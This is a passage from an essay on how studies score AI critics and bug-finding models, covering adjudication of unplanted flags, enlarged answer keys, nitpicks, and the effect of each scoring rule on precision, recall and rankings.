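The checkers first collect the flags and split any that make more than one claim. For example, CriticGPT, the critic that McAleese and colleagues trained, commented that the `startswith` test in the original file function allowed attacks through similarly named folders and through symlinks, which are files that redirect to another location. Both attacks work, though the second requires that someone can place a symlink inside the folder. But CriticGPT's suggested fix, comparing the two paths folder by folder, doesn't stop the symlink attack. A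 checker who treats the comment as one flag has to give a single verdict on both warnings and the fix.

Next, the checkers merge duplicates so that one verdict covers every report of the same flaw. They need a written rule for what counts as the same flaw. In *GBQA* (2026), a benchmark in which language models test games for bugs, reports are duplicates if they describe the same faulty behaviour under materially the same conditions, whatever their wording. In *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for finding bugs in whole code bases, the test is whether fixing the cause of one bug would also fix the other. By that test, reports about `/safedir_old` and `/safedir_backup` describe one flaw, while the symlink attack is separate because it needs its own fix.

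Merging duplicate flags affects the score as well as the workload. Without merging, a critic that describes one real flaw five times would get credit for five correct flags. A study can avoid this by crediting each unplanted flaw only once per review, as Song does with planted errors.

The checkers should not know which critic raised a flag, since they may trust some critics more than others. McAleese and colleagues hid the source of every critique from their raters and made sure that nobody in their evaluation rated their own critique.

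Then comes the check itself. For code, the best evidence is usually a short program that triggers the flaw. Two calls to the original file function are enough to settle two of the four flags:

```python
open_safe_file("/safedir_old/passwords.txt")  # returns the file: the startswith flaw is real
open_safe_file("/safedir/../etc/passwd")      # PermissionError: the ".." flag is spurious
```

Running the calls on the base material as well as the copy with the planted error helps separate existing problems from those the planting caused. A problem that appears in both was there before the planting. If it appears only in the altered copy, it is probably a consequence of the planted error, and a flag about it may belong with that error on the answer key.

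A failed test does not prove that a flag is wrong. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) gives AI agents written rules for checking suspected bugs. An agent must reach a decision on every suspected bug, and it may drop one only if it has evidence against the bug itself. A wrong explanation is not enough, and neither is the lack so far of an input that triggers the bug. The rules also forbid a test program from itself doing what the code is suspected of allowing. A test of the `startswith` flag should therefore only call the function, without bypassing its check.

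Each flag then gets a verdict of real, nitpick or spurious. Some accurate reports do not describe flaws. *GBQA*, for example, labels a report a "non-bug" if the behaviour is reproducible but intended by the game's design. A failure may also come from the test setup. In *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026), a tool explores how code behaves across many possible inputs in a simulated environment. An AI auditor decides whether each failure comes from the application, the simulation or the automatically written specification, and the system reports only those from the application.

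Finally, the study has to settle disagreements. McAleese and colleagues had a more experienced reviewer recheck a random sample of each rater's tasks, with a median of 14%. Paina and colleagues send disputed findings to a second pair of judges. Some flags will remain undecided, and leaving them out can change the result. If checkers confirm six of a critic's ten flags, reject two and cannot decide on the others, its precision is 75% without the undecided flags. If those flags are counted, it could be from 60% to 80%.

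### Asking the person who planted the flaw

In an early study, the people who had written the planted flaws also did the checking. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to criticise summaries that answered questions about a text, then tested whether its critiques helped people find flaws. Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, each with a flaw that its writer had tried to make hard to detect.

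Other participants criticised the summaries, either alone or with the help of eight model-written critiques. The researchers worried that people with assistance might accept bad suggestions, so they had each writer of a misleading summary describe the intended flaw, check whether the participants had found it, and judge whether each of the participants' critiques was valid.

| Result on misleading summaries | With model critiques | Without |
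|---|---|---|
| Participants found the intended flaw | 45% | 27% |
| Critiques that the writer judged valid | 71% | 73% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Valid and novel critiques per summary | 0.24 | 0.18 |

The share of critiques that were valid hardly changed with assistance, so assisted participants were not much more gullible. Because they wrote more critiques, they also wrote more invalid ones, roughly 0.4 per summary compared with 0.2 without assistance. Under the false-alarm rule, every valid critique about something other than the intended flaw would have counted against them.

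The evidence is weaker for flaws the writers had not thought of. The gap in valid and novel critiques is 0.06, with standard errors of 0.06 and 0.05, so it may be due to chance.

The writer of a flawed summary is well informed to check flags on it, because they have read the source and know what is wrong with the summary. But they are also judging criticism of their own work, and may reject a fair complaint about something they thought they had got right.

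### CriticGPT's rating form

McAleese and colleagues asked a broader set of questions. Their raters saw four critiques of the same code side by side, along with a description of the planted bug, and scored each critique from 1 to 7 on six questions. The table shows how a critic should score if it reports the `startswith` flaw when the planted bug is the write mode on the last line.

| Question for the rater | Effect of reporting the real but unplanted flaw |
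|---|---|
| Did the critique point out the bug described? | None |
| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | Better score, if the rater considers the flaw clear and severe |
| Does it have at least one nitpick? | None, unless the rater considers the flaw trivial |
| Does it have at least one fake problem? | None, unless the rater wrongly rejects the flag |
| How concise is it? | Possibly a slightly worse score |
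| How good is it relative to the others? | Probably a better score |

The first question measures planted recall, so a critic gets no credit there for finding other flaws. It can get credit for them on the question about missed problems. That question can also lower the other critics' scores, because a rater who learns of the `startswith` flaw from one critique may notice that the other three left it out.

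The form's weakness is that its fake-problem question covers the whole critique. A critique with one fake problem among ten claims gets the same answer as one with ten fake problems, so the form can't be used to calculate precision per flag. The question also makes longer critiques look less reliable, even when their claims are just as likely to be right. If each claim independently has a 10% chance of being fake, the chance that a critique of *n* claims contains at least one fake is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 19% for two claims, 34% for four and 52% for seven.

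The answers do give a rough range for the share of claims that are fake. If every critique has *n* claims and a share *h* of critiques contain a fake problem, the range runs from *h* ÷ *n* to *h*. CriticGPT averaged four comments per critique. If 40% of four-comment critiques had a fake problem, 10% to 40% of the comments could be fake.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than the programmers who reviewed the same code. The programmers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. For bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and an earlier rater had noticed, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of cases. The models' critiques had far more nitpicks and fake problems than the human ones, though CriticGPT's had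 fewer than ChatGPT's. Critiques by people working with CriticGPT had more than the human ones but fewer than the models'.

McAleese and colleagues also found that a version of CriticGPT without an additional search step had learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. On naturally occurring bugs, its critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. The form gave credit for reporting other severe problems, but most of the training data came from code with planted bugs, so training did less to reward looking for other kinds of error.

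### Checking flags on published papers

*To Err Is Human* measures its checker's precision by adjudicating the mistakes it flags, and its recall by planting errors in a separate set of papers. The checker uses GPT-5 first to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and then to remove false positives and mark the mistakes that could affect a paper's results or mislead readers.

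To measure precision, the researchers took a random sample of 60 published papers in which the checker had reported at least one of these potentially substantive mistakes. They divided the papers among themselves and examined all 316 of the checker's flags, confirming 263, a precision of 83.2%. One confirmed flag concerned a paper that gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs, when the real figure was about 0.3 million. A paper can make this mistake without contradicting itself, so the person checking the flag needed to know the dataset or look it up.

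To measure recall, the researchers made three copies of each of five papers that team members had co-written and planted six mistakes in every copy, for a total of 90. The checker read each copy three times and caught 60.0% of the planted mistakes on average, doing best on mathematics (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%). The researchers ignored any mistakes that were already in the papers.

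Measuring recall requires a complete list of the mistakes in a paper, but precision requires only a verdict on each flag, so the researchers could measure it on unaltered published papers. Planting mistakes in those papers would have raised precision without making the checker any better. The checker made about 5.3 flags per paper, of which 4.4 were right. If each paper had contained six more mistakes and the checker had caught 60% of them, precision would have risen to about 90%.

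Using separate papers therefore keeps the planted mistakes from inflating precision, but it makes precision and recall hard to combine. An F1 score calculated from 83.2% precision and 60.0% recall would not describe the checker's performance on any one set of papers. The same problem affects estimates of the total number of mistakes in the 60 papers. Dividing the 263 confirmed mistakes by 0.6 gives about 438, or 7.3 per paper, but this estimate holds only if natural mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones.

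The 83.2% covers flags that survived the second GPT-5 pass, in papers where the system reported a serious problem. Only 24% to 36% of papers had such a report, depending on the conference or journal. The people who checked the flags had also built the system, and they knew that every flag came from it.

### When the experts found almost nothing

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) reached a very different result in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. Their benchmark, SPOT, has 83 papers with 91 unplanted errors that the papers' authors acknowledged, each serious enough for a correction or a retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its flags matched one.

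Those scores treat the list of errors as complete, so any other flag counts as a false positive. Son and colleagues tested this assumption on a few papers, using the flags from o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Experts in the relevant fields examined each unmatched flag, and the researchers asked the paper's authors when an expert was unsure. They report only one genuine error missing from the list. Gemini flagged a surface area given in square centimetres per gram instead of square metres per gram, which differ by a factor of 10,000. They conclude that such finds are "highly unlikely".

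Many of the rejected flags looked plausible. In one chemistry paper, o3 flagged a contradiction between an optimal acid concentration of 0.006–0.016 M and the 0.2 M the chemists used in their experiments. The lower figure was the acid's concentration in the final mixture, and the higher one was its concentration before they added it. A checker without chemical knowledge could easily have confirmed the flag.

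The experts also found that a critic can correctly flag an error in the text it read that isn't in the original paper. In an early run, the software that converted one mathematics paper to text dropped symbols from its formulas, and both models reported the damage as mistakes. When the researchers corrected the text and ran o3 again, it reported no errors. Checkers therefore need to see both the original paper and the version the critic read.

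The experts' review is too small to show that the list is nearly complete. It covered five papers and flags from two models that were new in early 2025. It also left some flags without a specific verdict. On a paper about thin films, o3 and Gemini both objected that the text gave two conductivities for the untreated material. The discussion rejects several other flags about that paper but does not mention this one. On a paper that disputes the greenhouse effect, o3 objected that the author had confused how long a carbon dioxide molecule stays in the air with how long a rise in concentration lasts. The discussion does not assess this objection either, although it is a standard criticism of such arguments.

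Son and colleagues accept that their list may be incomplete, because an author's retraction note may not name every result an error affects, and a paper may have smaller, unrelated errors. They recommend a second review by experts, especially in fields with long chains of reasoning or deep specialisation. They also advise readers who doubt the list is complete to rely on recall.

### Checking bugs by running the code

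In code, a checker can often demonstrate that a flagged bug is real instead of relying on opinion. Paina and colleagues took 20 software projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. These naturally occurring bugs served as the answer key. Ten models then searched the old code, and most produced thousands of findings. No model found more than 20.8% of the listed bugs, and at most 8.1% of any model's findings were on the list.

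The researchers then gave a panel of AI judges 100 findings from each of nine models. Each judge had the code and the bug report, and was told to produce a proof of concept, a demonstration of the bug on an input that a real user might supply. Two models judged each finding first. If they disagreed, two others judged it, and if those disagreed too, the result was inconclusive.

The panel confirmed 84% of the findings that were not on the list and 96% of those that were. The false-alarm rule would have counted more than nine in ten findings as wrong, whereas the panel judged about 85% to be right. In one of their own tests, the researchers graded 180 findings by hand without seeing the model's name or the panel's verdict. They agreed with the panel on 93% of the 131 findings on which both reached a verdict, which supports the panel's judgments.

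These figures leave out the inconclusive findings, which are probably the hardest to check, so the true share of real bugs could be lower. Paina and colleagues also tested some of the judge models as bug finders. A judge that makes the same mistake about the code as a finder could accept the finder's false report.

Adjudication also revealed differences between models with similar strict precision. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 had strict precision between 4.8% and 6.4%, only slightly below most of the others. But the panel confirmed 64% to 73% of their findings, compared with 89% to 95% for the other models.

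### What to do with nitpicks

Checkers can agree that a flag is correct but disagree about whether it deserves credit. Few people would want a critic that filled its reviews with nitpicks like the remark about the named constant. A study can count nitpicks as real flaws, count them as false alarms, or leave them out of the calculation.

The choice of treatment can matter more than whether the flags are true. In *To Err Is Human*, the researchers classed only 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive. The other 177 were lesser ones, such as wrong cross-references or typos in formulas that did not affect the main results. The table applies each treatment to those figures and to the four flags on the file function.

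| Treatment of minor flaws | File function | *To Err Is Human* |
|---|---|---|
| Count as real | 3 of 4 (75%) | 263 of 316 (83%) |
| Leave out | 2 of 3 (67%) | 86 of 139 (62%) |
| Count as false alarms | 2 of 4 (50%) | 86 of 316 (27%) |

The last figure is harsh, because most authors would want to correct a typo in a formula. But a reader who wants a critic to find only serious mistakes would be disappointed by one advertised at 83%. The study's sample favours the checker here, since every paper in it had at least one flag that the checker rated substantive.

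Severity grades avoid the choice because readers can calculate precision for whichever levels they care about. Saunders and colleagues had participants grade each critique from minor to critical, and found that the model's help increased the number of critiques at every level, though most of the added ones were minor. *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* uses four levels, from "critical" for data loss and security problems down to "low" for real bugs that an earlier check in the program already catches.

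Checkers cannot always assign those grades from the base material alone. If the rest of the program passes only paths from a fixed list to `open_safe_file`, nobody can exploit the `startswith` flaw. If it passes whatever a user types, the flaw is critical. The system in *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* tests this by trying to trigger each reproduced bug through a public entry point of the running application. A planted-error study that uses isolated functions has no application to run, so its checkers have to assume how people will use the code. The study should state that assumption.

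A working demonstration also doesn't prove that anyone cares about a bug. Paina and colleagues used the rate at which maintainers had been fixing old bugs to estimate that only 21% to 27% of the models' findings would be fixed within ten years. Since about 85% of the findings were valid, more than two thirds of the real bugs would remain unfixed after a decade. Some may be too minor to fix, but others may remain only because the maintainers don't know about them, and we can't distinguish these cases from the fixing rate alone.

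## Enlarging the answer key with what critics find

Adjudication leaves the answer key unchanged, but a study that enlarges the key rescores every reviewer against the longer list, including those that finished before anyone reported the new flaw. In the file function, the recall of a critic that reported only the write-mode error drops from one out of one to one out of two once the `startswith` flaw is added to the key.

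### How an unchanged review loses recall

Suppose a program has ten planted errors. Reviewer A catches six of them and reviewer B catches five. B also reports four real flaws that nobody planted, and A reports one of those four. Checkers confirm them all, so the answer key grows to 14 entries. Reviewer C then reads the program and catches five planted errors, one of B's four flaws and six real flaws that neither A nor B mentioned, which brings the key to 20 entries.

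| Reviewer | Planted errors only (10) | With B's finds (14) | With C's finds (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 (60%) | 7 (50%) | 7 (35%) |
| B | 5 (50%) | 9 (64%) | 9 (45%) |
| C | 5 (50%) | 6 (43%) | 12 (60%) |

A's recall falls from 60% to 35% even though its review is unchanged. A different reviewer also ranks first under each version of the key.

If a reviewer caught *h* of the *n* entries on the old key and had already reported *a* of the *m* new ones, its recall moves from *h* ÷ *n* to (*h* + *a*) ÷ (*n* + *m*). Recall falls whenever *a* ÷ *m* is less than *h* ÷ *n*. To keep its 60%, A would have needed to report 60% of the flaws the other reviewers went on to find.

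A recall figure on a growing key means little unless the study reports which version of the key it used. The experimenter also has to keep every reviewer's full output, because rescoring needs the original flags. Recall on the planted errors doesn't change as the key grows, so a study can report it next to the changing figure.

### Why a study might accept this

Unlike adjudication, an enlarged key penalizes a critic that overlooks a serious security hole nobody planted. It also saves work, because checkers confirm each flaw once, and later reports of it need only be matched to the key.

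Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind CodeReviewBench, enlarged a key this way in *AACR-Bench*, though with natural issues and no planted ones. They began with 391 issues that people had raised on 200 pull requests. Six language models then reviewed the same pull requests through two review tools, and 80 software engineers examined 2,145 of the models' comments. At least two engineers judged each comment independently, and a core team of six settled disagreements. This added 1,114 issues, so nearly three quarters of the final 1,505 came from models.

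The researchers then scored five of the six models on the finished key. GPT-5.2, reading only the changes and their description, matched 47.1% of the entries, but only 7.0% of its comments matched anything. Zhang, Yu and colleagues attribute such low precision to noise. However, their scoring compares comments only with the key, so the other 93% include any real issue that the model reported for the first time in this round. Once its key stops growing, a study that scores this way again counts every unmatched comment as a false alarm, though the key is now longer.

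### A list that kept growing

Nobody has shown when such a list is long enough. In CodeReviewBench, every new pass over the 50 pull requests turned up more real issues. Greptile, which sells a code-review tool, compiled the first list of issues, and Augment, another vendor, revised it. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Martian, then removed a wrong entry and added severity grades, leaving 136 issues. An employee of each vendor co-wrote the paper, and the benchmark scores both vendors' tools. Zhang and colleagues disclose this and say they audited the vendors' data before using it.

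To look for gaps in the list, the team took the comments from 20 review tools that matched nothing on it. They grouped comments on the same pull request by similarity of wording, giving rare words more weight, and found 41 groups in which at least three independent tools raised the same concern, about 30% as many as the list had entries. The team read the largest groups and found many real bugs. Ten tools reported the same off-by-one error in a style sheet, and five noticed that a page displayed raw HTML without cleaning it, which lets an attacker run scripts in a visitor's browser. Other groups described real but minor problems that the annotators may have left out on purpose.

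Agreement between tools is weak evidence that a flaw is real, because tools that share training data or an underlying model can make the same mistake. Requiring three tools to agree also excludes any flaw that only one or two can detect.

The list also had entries that did not belong on it. All 20 tools missed the same six listed issues, four of which were minor style points that an experienced reviewer would usually skip. At least three other entries were wrong or debatable, including one that counted the use of a Python 3.13 feature as a flaw in a project that targets Python 3.13. Maintaining a key therefore means removing entries as well as adding them, and either change affects every tool's recall.

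Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gaps make precision look too low and recall too high. They are right about precision as long as the missing concerns are real. Whether they are right about recall depends on the inequality above. If all 41 extra concerns joined the list, a tool that caught 68 of the 136 issues and none of the 41 would fall from 50% to 38% recall. But the 41 were identified because several tools reported them, and a tool that caught the same 68 issues and 30 of the 41 would rise to 55%.

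### Letting the developer decide

Zhang and colleagues went further and decided to stop relying on lists of flaws, because a third party who compiles one does not know what the code's author cares about. Their main benchmark instead counts a flag as useful if the developer acts on it.

Every day their software searches public activity on GitHub, a site where developers share code, for accepted pull requests that a review tool has commented on. A language model extracts the tool's suggestions and the issues that the developer fixed after the review, then pairs the two lists. The software counts suggestions with no matching fix as false positives and fixes with no matching suggestion as misses. The model has judged more than 500,000 pull requests reviewed by 18 tools. More than half of the pull requests the team collected showed no human activity after the review, so nobody could tell a rejected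 suggestion from an unread one. The default filters remove these and any pull requests that bots opened, leaving 41%.

Each pull request thus gets its own key, made of the developer's fixes, and nobody has to enlarge it. The tool under test still affects the key, because a flaw that the developer repairs only because the tool pointed it out counts towards the tool's recall. A flaw that both the tool and the developer overlook never appears on the key.

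The team ran two checks with human experts. In one, the experts repeated the pairing step for 125 suggestions without seeing the model's answers. They were uncertain about 14 and agreed with the model on 95 of the other 111 (85.6%). This check tests only the pairing, since the experts worked from the model's list of fixes.

The other check tested whether the comments were right. Experts compared 150 comments with the full code changes, without knowing how the developer had responded. They rated 36 accurate, 80 partly accurate and 34 inaccurate. Some had marked a comment down only because a later commit had already fixed the problem, so the team searched the experts' explanations for phrases such as "already fixed" and counted 55 of the partly accurate comments as real. With the 36 accurate comments, that gives 91 real issues out of 150, or 60.7%, most of which were counted only because of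 this adjustment.

Developers tended to act on more suggestions from tools whose comments the experts more often judged real. The rank correlation across 11 tools was 0.69, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Because the comparison is between tools, it doesn't show whether developers acted on the real issues and ignored the imaginary ones. One of the tools also contributed only six comments.

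There are several reasons why action and truth come apart:

- A developer may agree with a flag and leave the flaw alone because other work matters more, or fix it in a later pull request that the software does not connect to the first.
- In a one-person project, the author may accept every suggestion, including wrong ones.
- A colleague may raise the same concern, and the model may credit the fix to the colleague's version. Average precision fell from 59.6% to 55.1% on pull requests with at least two human reviewers. Zhang and colleagues offer this as one explanation, the other being that such pull requests are more complex.
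- Developers may simply prefer suggestions that are easy to carry out.

The choice of verdict also affects how tools rank. Zhang and colleagues scored 11 tools both by developer action and against the expert list. The two rankings agreed fairly well on precision (0.69) but were unrelated on F1 (−0.05).

### Bugs that maintainers went on to fix

No developer maintains the altered copy in a planted-error study, so researchers cannot use this verdict directly. If the base material is an old version of a live project, though, the project's later history shows which flaws people fixed. Paina and colleagues built PROBE's answer key from that kind of record, which has the advantage that no critic contributes to it.

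The researchers started with 13,254 commits, which are recorded changes to a project's code. A language model picked out those that fixed bugs and extracted 4,763 candidate bugs. The researchers traced each candidate back to the old version and dropped any whose code did not exist yet. A coding agent checked whether the rest were already bugs at that time, and after merging duplicates the team had 2,457 bugs.

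They also audited this key. An AI agent with access to the project history rejected 209 of the entries (8.5%). One of the researchers labelled a sample of 100 without seeing the agent's verdicts and rejected 12. The agent had rejected 17 of the same 100, and only six entries were on both lists. Because this agreement was weak (a kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), the team kept every entry. Roughly one entry in ten may be wrong, but the team can't reliably identify which ones.

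Agents mostly find other bugs than these, though most of their findings appear to be real too. The researchers sorted the bugs into 33 types, of which these four show the contrast:

| Type of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' findings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Boundary value not handled, such as an empty list | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| No branch for a supported kind of input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
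| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |

Maintainers also fixed more bugs that appear only in a particular environment (10.8% against 4.7%) or that a person has to see on the screen (3.8% against 0.7%). Paina and colleagues suggest that people notice when software visibly fails or does not match its description, whereas agents mostly read the code and find logic errors.

The mismatch persists within a single type. Two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna typically overlapped about six times as much with each other as either did with the maintainers' fixes. Different models also tend to find the same bugs. Another model had a 5% chance of finding a maintainer-fixed bug if none of nine Luna runs found it, and an 87% chance if all nine did.

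Adding agents' finds to a key can bias it toward these habits. Ten Luna runs produced 7,472 distinct findings, three times the number of maintainer-fixed bugs. Even after checkers removed the false findings, a key combining the rest with those bugs would consist mainly of what Luna tends to notice. A second model with similar habits would score well on it, while a person who tests software by using it would score badly.

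The number of distinct findings may also keep growing without limit. Runs six to ten raised it from 5,689 to 7,472. Paina and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the number of findings that turned up in one run, two runs and so on. The best-fitting version has a core of findings that recur in almost every run and an endless supply of rare ones. After many runs *r*, its total grows in proportion to *r*^0.29, so doubling the number of runs would add about 22%.

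A program has a finite number of real bugs. If it has *U* real bugs and the runs have produced *K* distinct findings, at least a fraction 1 − *U* ÷ *K* of the findings must be false. With 6,000 real bugs and 10,000 findings, at least 40% are false. The predicted growth in findings comes from extending a curve fitted to ten runs of one model and five of another, and it would be exaggerated if two descriptions of the same bug were counted separately. The prediction is still a good reason to check each finding before adding it to the answer key, and to give every contributor the same number of runs.

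### Unjudged documents in search evaluation

Researchers who evaluate search engines have faced this problem for decades. They need to know which documents are relevant to a query in a collection too large to read in full. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) describes the usual solution, pooling. At TREC, a long-running series of evaluations, organisers merge the top results of many search engines, and an assessor judges each document in that pool. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant in scoring.

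The method makes good use of the assessor's time. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), an account of a TREC evaluation on COVID-19 literature, explains that a random sample small enough to judge within the budget would probably contain no relevant documents. Search engines rank the documents most likely to be relevant first, so their combined top results should contain most of the relevant ones. Critics' flags similarly direct checkers to the places where flaws are likely.

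An enlarged key can be unfair to systems that arrive later. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) distinguishes fairness, meaning that the judgments do not favour some contributors over others, from reusability, meaning that they are also fair to systems that contributed nothing. A key of 14 entries can be fair to A and B, whose finds the checkers have judged, but unfair to C. The risk is greatest when all the contributors are of one type and the newcomer is of another. The paper's example is a pool built from the results of older search methods and then used to evaluate neural ones, which may retrieve relevant documents that no assessor has seen.

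Researchers measure the bias by treating the documents that only one system found as irrelevant and checking how far that system's score drops. In the example above, deleting the six flaws that only C reported would lower its score from 60% to 43% and move it from first place to last. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) applied the test to six families of search model on four datasets. Leaving families out reversed the order of a pair of systems ten times on one dataset, eight times on another, once on a third and never on the fourth, where the families' results overlapped more. Judging the new documents whenever a system joined removed all 19 reversals.

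Other evidence is more reassuring. *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (2023) examined 58 systems that had not contributed to the pool for the 1999 TREC evaluation and found no strong bias against them. *Overview of EIREX 2011* (2012) used pools of increasing size to score 15 student-built systems that had not contributed to them either. Once a pool held more than 55 documents, adding five more usually changed one of the main scores by less than 0.5%. The collection was small, but a planted-error study could use the same procedure, recording how much each enlargement of its answer key changes the scores and stopping when they settle.

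In code review, they probably would not settle. A pool works well for systems that did not contribute to it when different systems find much the same things, but on average only 57% of the findings in one Luna run turned up in another run of the same model. A study can at least show how much gaps in the key could affect a new critic's score. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) counts a new system's "judgment holes", the results that nobody has judged, and then how many of them are relevant. A planted-error study could likewise count the new critic's flags that match nothing on the key, and then how many of those checkers confirm.

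Leaving contributors out cannot reveal flaws that every contributor missed. In Litvak's psychology papers, for example, eleven systems missed the same seven omissions. He knew about them only because he had planted them, and a key built from what the systems found would not have included them.

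## How the scoring rule changes reported precision and recall

The same review can get very different scores under the four rules. Suppose a critic returns *H* flags that match planted errors (hits), *U* unmatched flags for real but unplanted flaws, and *F* false flags. A nitpick counts toward *U* or *F*, depending on the study. We assume for now that every matched flag is correct.

| Treatment of unmatched flags | Precision | Recall |
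|---|---|---|
| Count all as false alarms | *H* ÷ (*H* + *U* + *F*) | Planted errors only |
| Leave unscored | None reported | Planted errors only |
| Check, then drop the real ones | *H* ÷ (*H* + *F*) | Planted errors only |
| Check, then credit the real ones | (*H* + *U*) ÷ (*H* + *U* + *F*) | Planted errors only |
| Check, then add the real ones to the key | (*H* + *U*) ÷ (*H* + *U* + *F*) | Planted errors and confirmed unplanted flaws |

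Dropping is a milder form of adjudication in which the checkers confirm that a flag is real and then remove it from the calculation. With the nitpick left out, the review of the file function has one flag for the planted error, one for a real but unplanted flaw (`startswith`) and one false alarm. Its precision is 33% if the study counts the `startswith` flag as a false alarm, 50% if it drops the flag and 67% if it credits it.

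### Verified precision from two numbers

Let *h* be strict precision and *x* the share of unmatched flags that are real, or *U* ÷ (*U* + *F*). Matched flags make up a share *h* of the review. The unmatched flags make up the other 1 − *h*, and a share *x* of those are real. Therefore:

- Verified precision = *h* + (1 − *h*)*x*
- Precision with the real unmatched flags dropped = *h* ÷ (1 − (1 − *h*)*x*)

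When *h* is small, verified precision is almost the same as *x*. When Paina and colleagues searched for old bugs, strict precision (*h*) was about 7% and the judges confirmed 84% of the unmatched findings (*x*). The formula gives 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.84, or 85%, which agrees with the share of all findings that the judges confirmed and is about one percentage point higher than *x*.

Strict precision also depends on how many errors the experimenter planted. If each of the 71 errors that GPT-5.5 caught with high reasoning on Litvak's papers accounts for one of its 512 findings, its strict precision is 13.9%. If Litvak had planted five errors in each paper instead of ten, and the model had caught the same share and made the same other comments, its strict precision would have been 7.5%. With twenty errors per paper, it would have been 24.4%. Strict precision is therefore comparable between two studies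 only if they planted errors at similar density in similar material.

### When two critics change places

If the same share *x* of both critics' unmatched flags is real, crediting those flags cannot reverse the critics' order on precision, but it multiplies the gap between them by 1 − *x*. For example, if half of each critic's unmatched flags are real, strict precision of 30% and 20% becomes verified precision of 65% and 60%. Dropping the real unmatched flags from the calculation also preserves the order.

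The order can change only if *x* differs between the critics. The spurious share of a critic's flags is (1 − *h*)(1 − *x*), and the critic with the smaller spurious share has the higher verified precision. Call the critic with the higher strict precision A and the other B. B overtakes A when

(1 − *x*<sub>B</sub>) ÷ (1 − *x*<sub>A</sub>) < (1 − *h*<sub>A</sub>) ÷ (1 − *h*<sub>B</sub>)

A modest difference in the share of unmatched flags that are real is often enough to reverse a precision ranking. On Song's ten pieces of code, strict precision was 46.9% for the writer model in a new session and 35.6% for GPT-5.4 with the request. If half of the writer model's unmatched flags are real, GPT-5.4 has the higher verified precision once 59% of its own are. If none of the writer model's are real, GPT-5.4 needs 18%. These thresholds are approximate because Song averages precision over reviews instead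 of pooling the flags.

In the bug-finding data, Claude Sonnet 5 had higher strict precision than Muse Spark 1.3 (5.8% versus 4.8%), but the judges confirmed a smaller share of its sampled findings (64% versus 71%). The 95% intervals for the confirmed shares, 54–73% and 60–80%, overlap heavily, so the reversal may be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues had experts check even smaller samples of comments from review tools. Developers acted on 58.5% of Copilot's suggestions and 57.1% of Augment's, but the experts judged 63.2% of Copilot's 19 sampled comments real, against 75.0% of Augment's eight. For a third tool, Qodo, developers acted on 48.8% of suggestions, and the experts judged only 35.7% of its 14 sampled comments real. If every suggestion developers acted on were correct, at least 48.8% of Qodo's suggestions would be real, so either the 14 comments were unusually poor or some of the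 suggestions counted as hits were wrong.

### Litvak's results with precision added

Unlike with precision, two critics can swap ranks on F1 even when the same share of their unmatched findings is real. Litvak's counts show how easily this happens. He reports no precision, so the figures below are calculated from his counts, assuming that each caught error accounts for exactly one finding and that *x* is the same for every system. The last two columns suppose, only as an illustration, that a quarter of unmatched findings are real.

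| System | Planted recall | Strict precision | Strict F1 | F1 if a quarter are real and dropped | F1 if a quarter are real and credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71% | 13.9% | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66% | 9.4% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60% | 14.3% | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 16.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
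| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 19.0% | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Refine.ink | 57% | 18.7% | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56% | 20.1% | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52% | 22.9% | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 20.7% | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% | 18.0% | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Reviewer3 | 30% | 24.0% | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

GPT-5.5 caught the most planted errors, but its reviews are so long that under the strict rule its F1 ranks ninth of eleven, behind Reviewer3, which caught the fewest. Under these assumptions, strict F1 simplifies to 2*H* ÷ (flags + planted errors), where *H* is the number of planted errors caught. That is 142 ÷ 612 (0.23) for GPT-5.5 and 60 ÷ 225 (0.27) for Reviewer3.

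Reviewer3's lead over GPT-5.5 is fragile. If the study credits real unmatched findings, GPT-5.5 overtakes Reviewer3 once about 5% of both systems' unmatched findings are real. If the study excludes them from scoring, GPT-5.5 overtakes Reviewer3 at about 37%. Crediting them moves every system's precision towards 100%, which shrinks the differences in precision, so the ranking depends mainly on recall.

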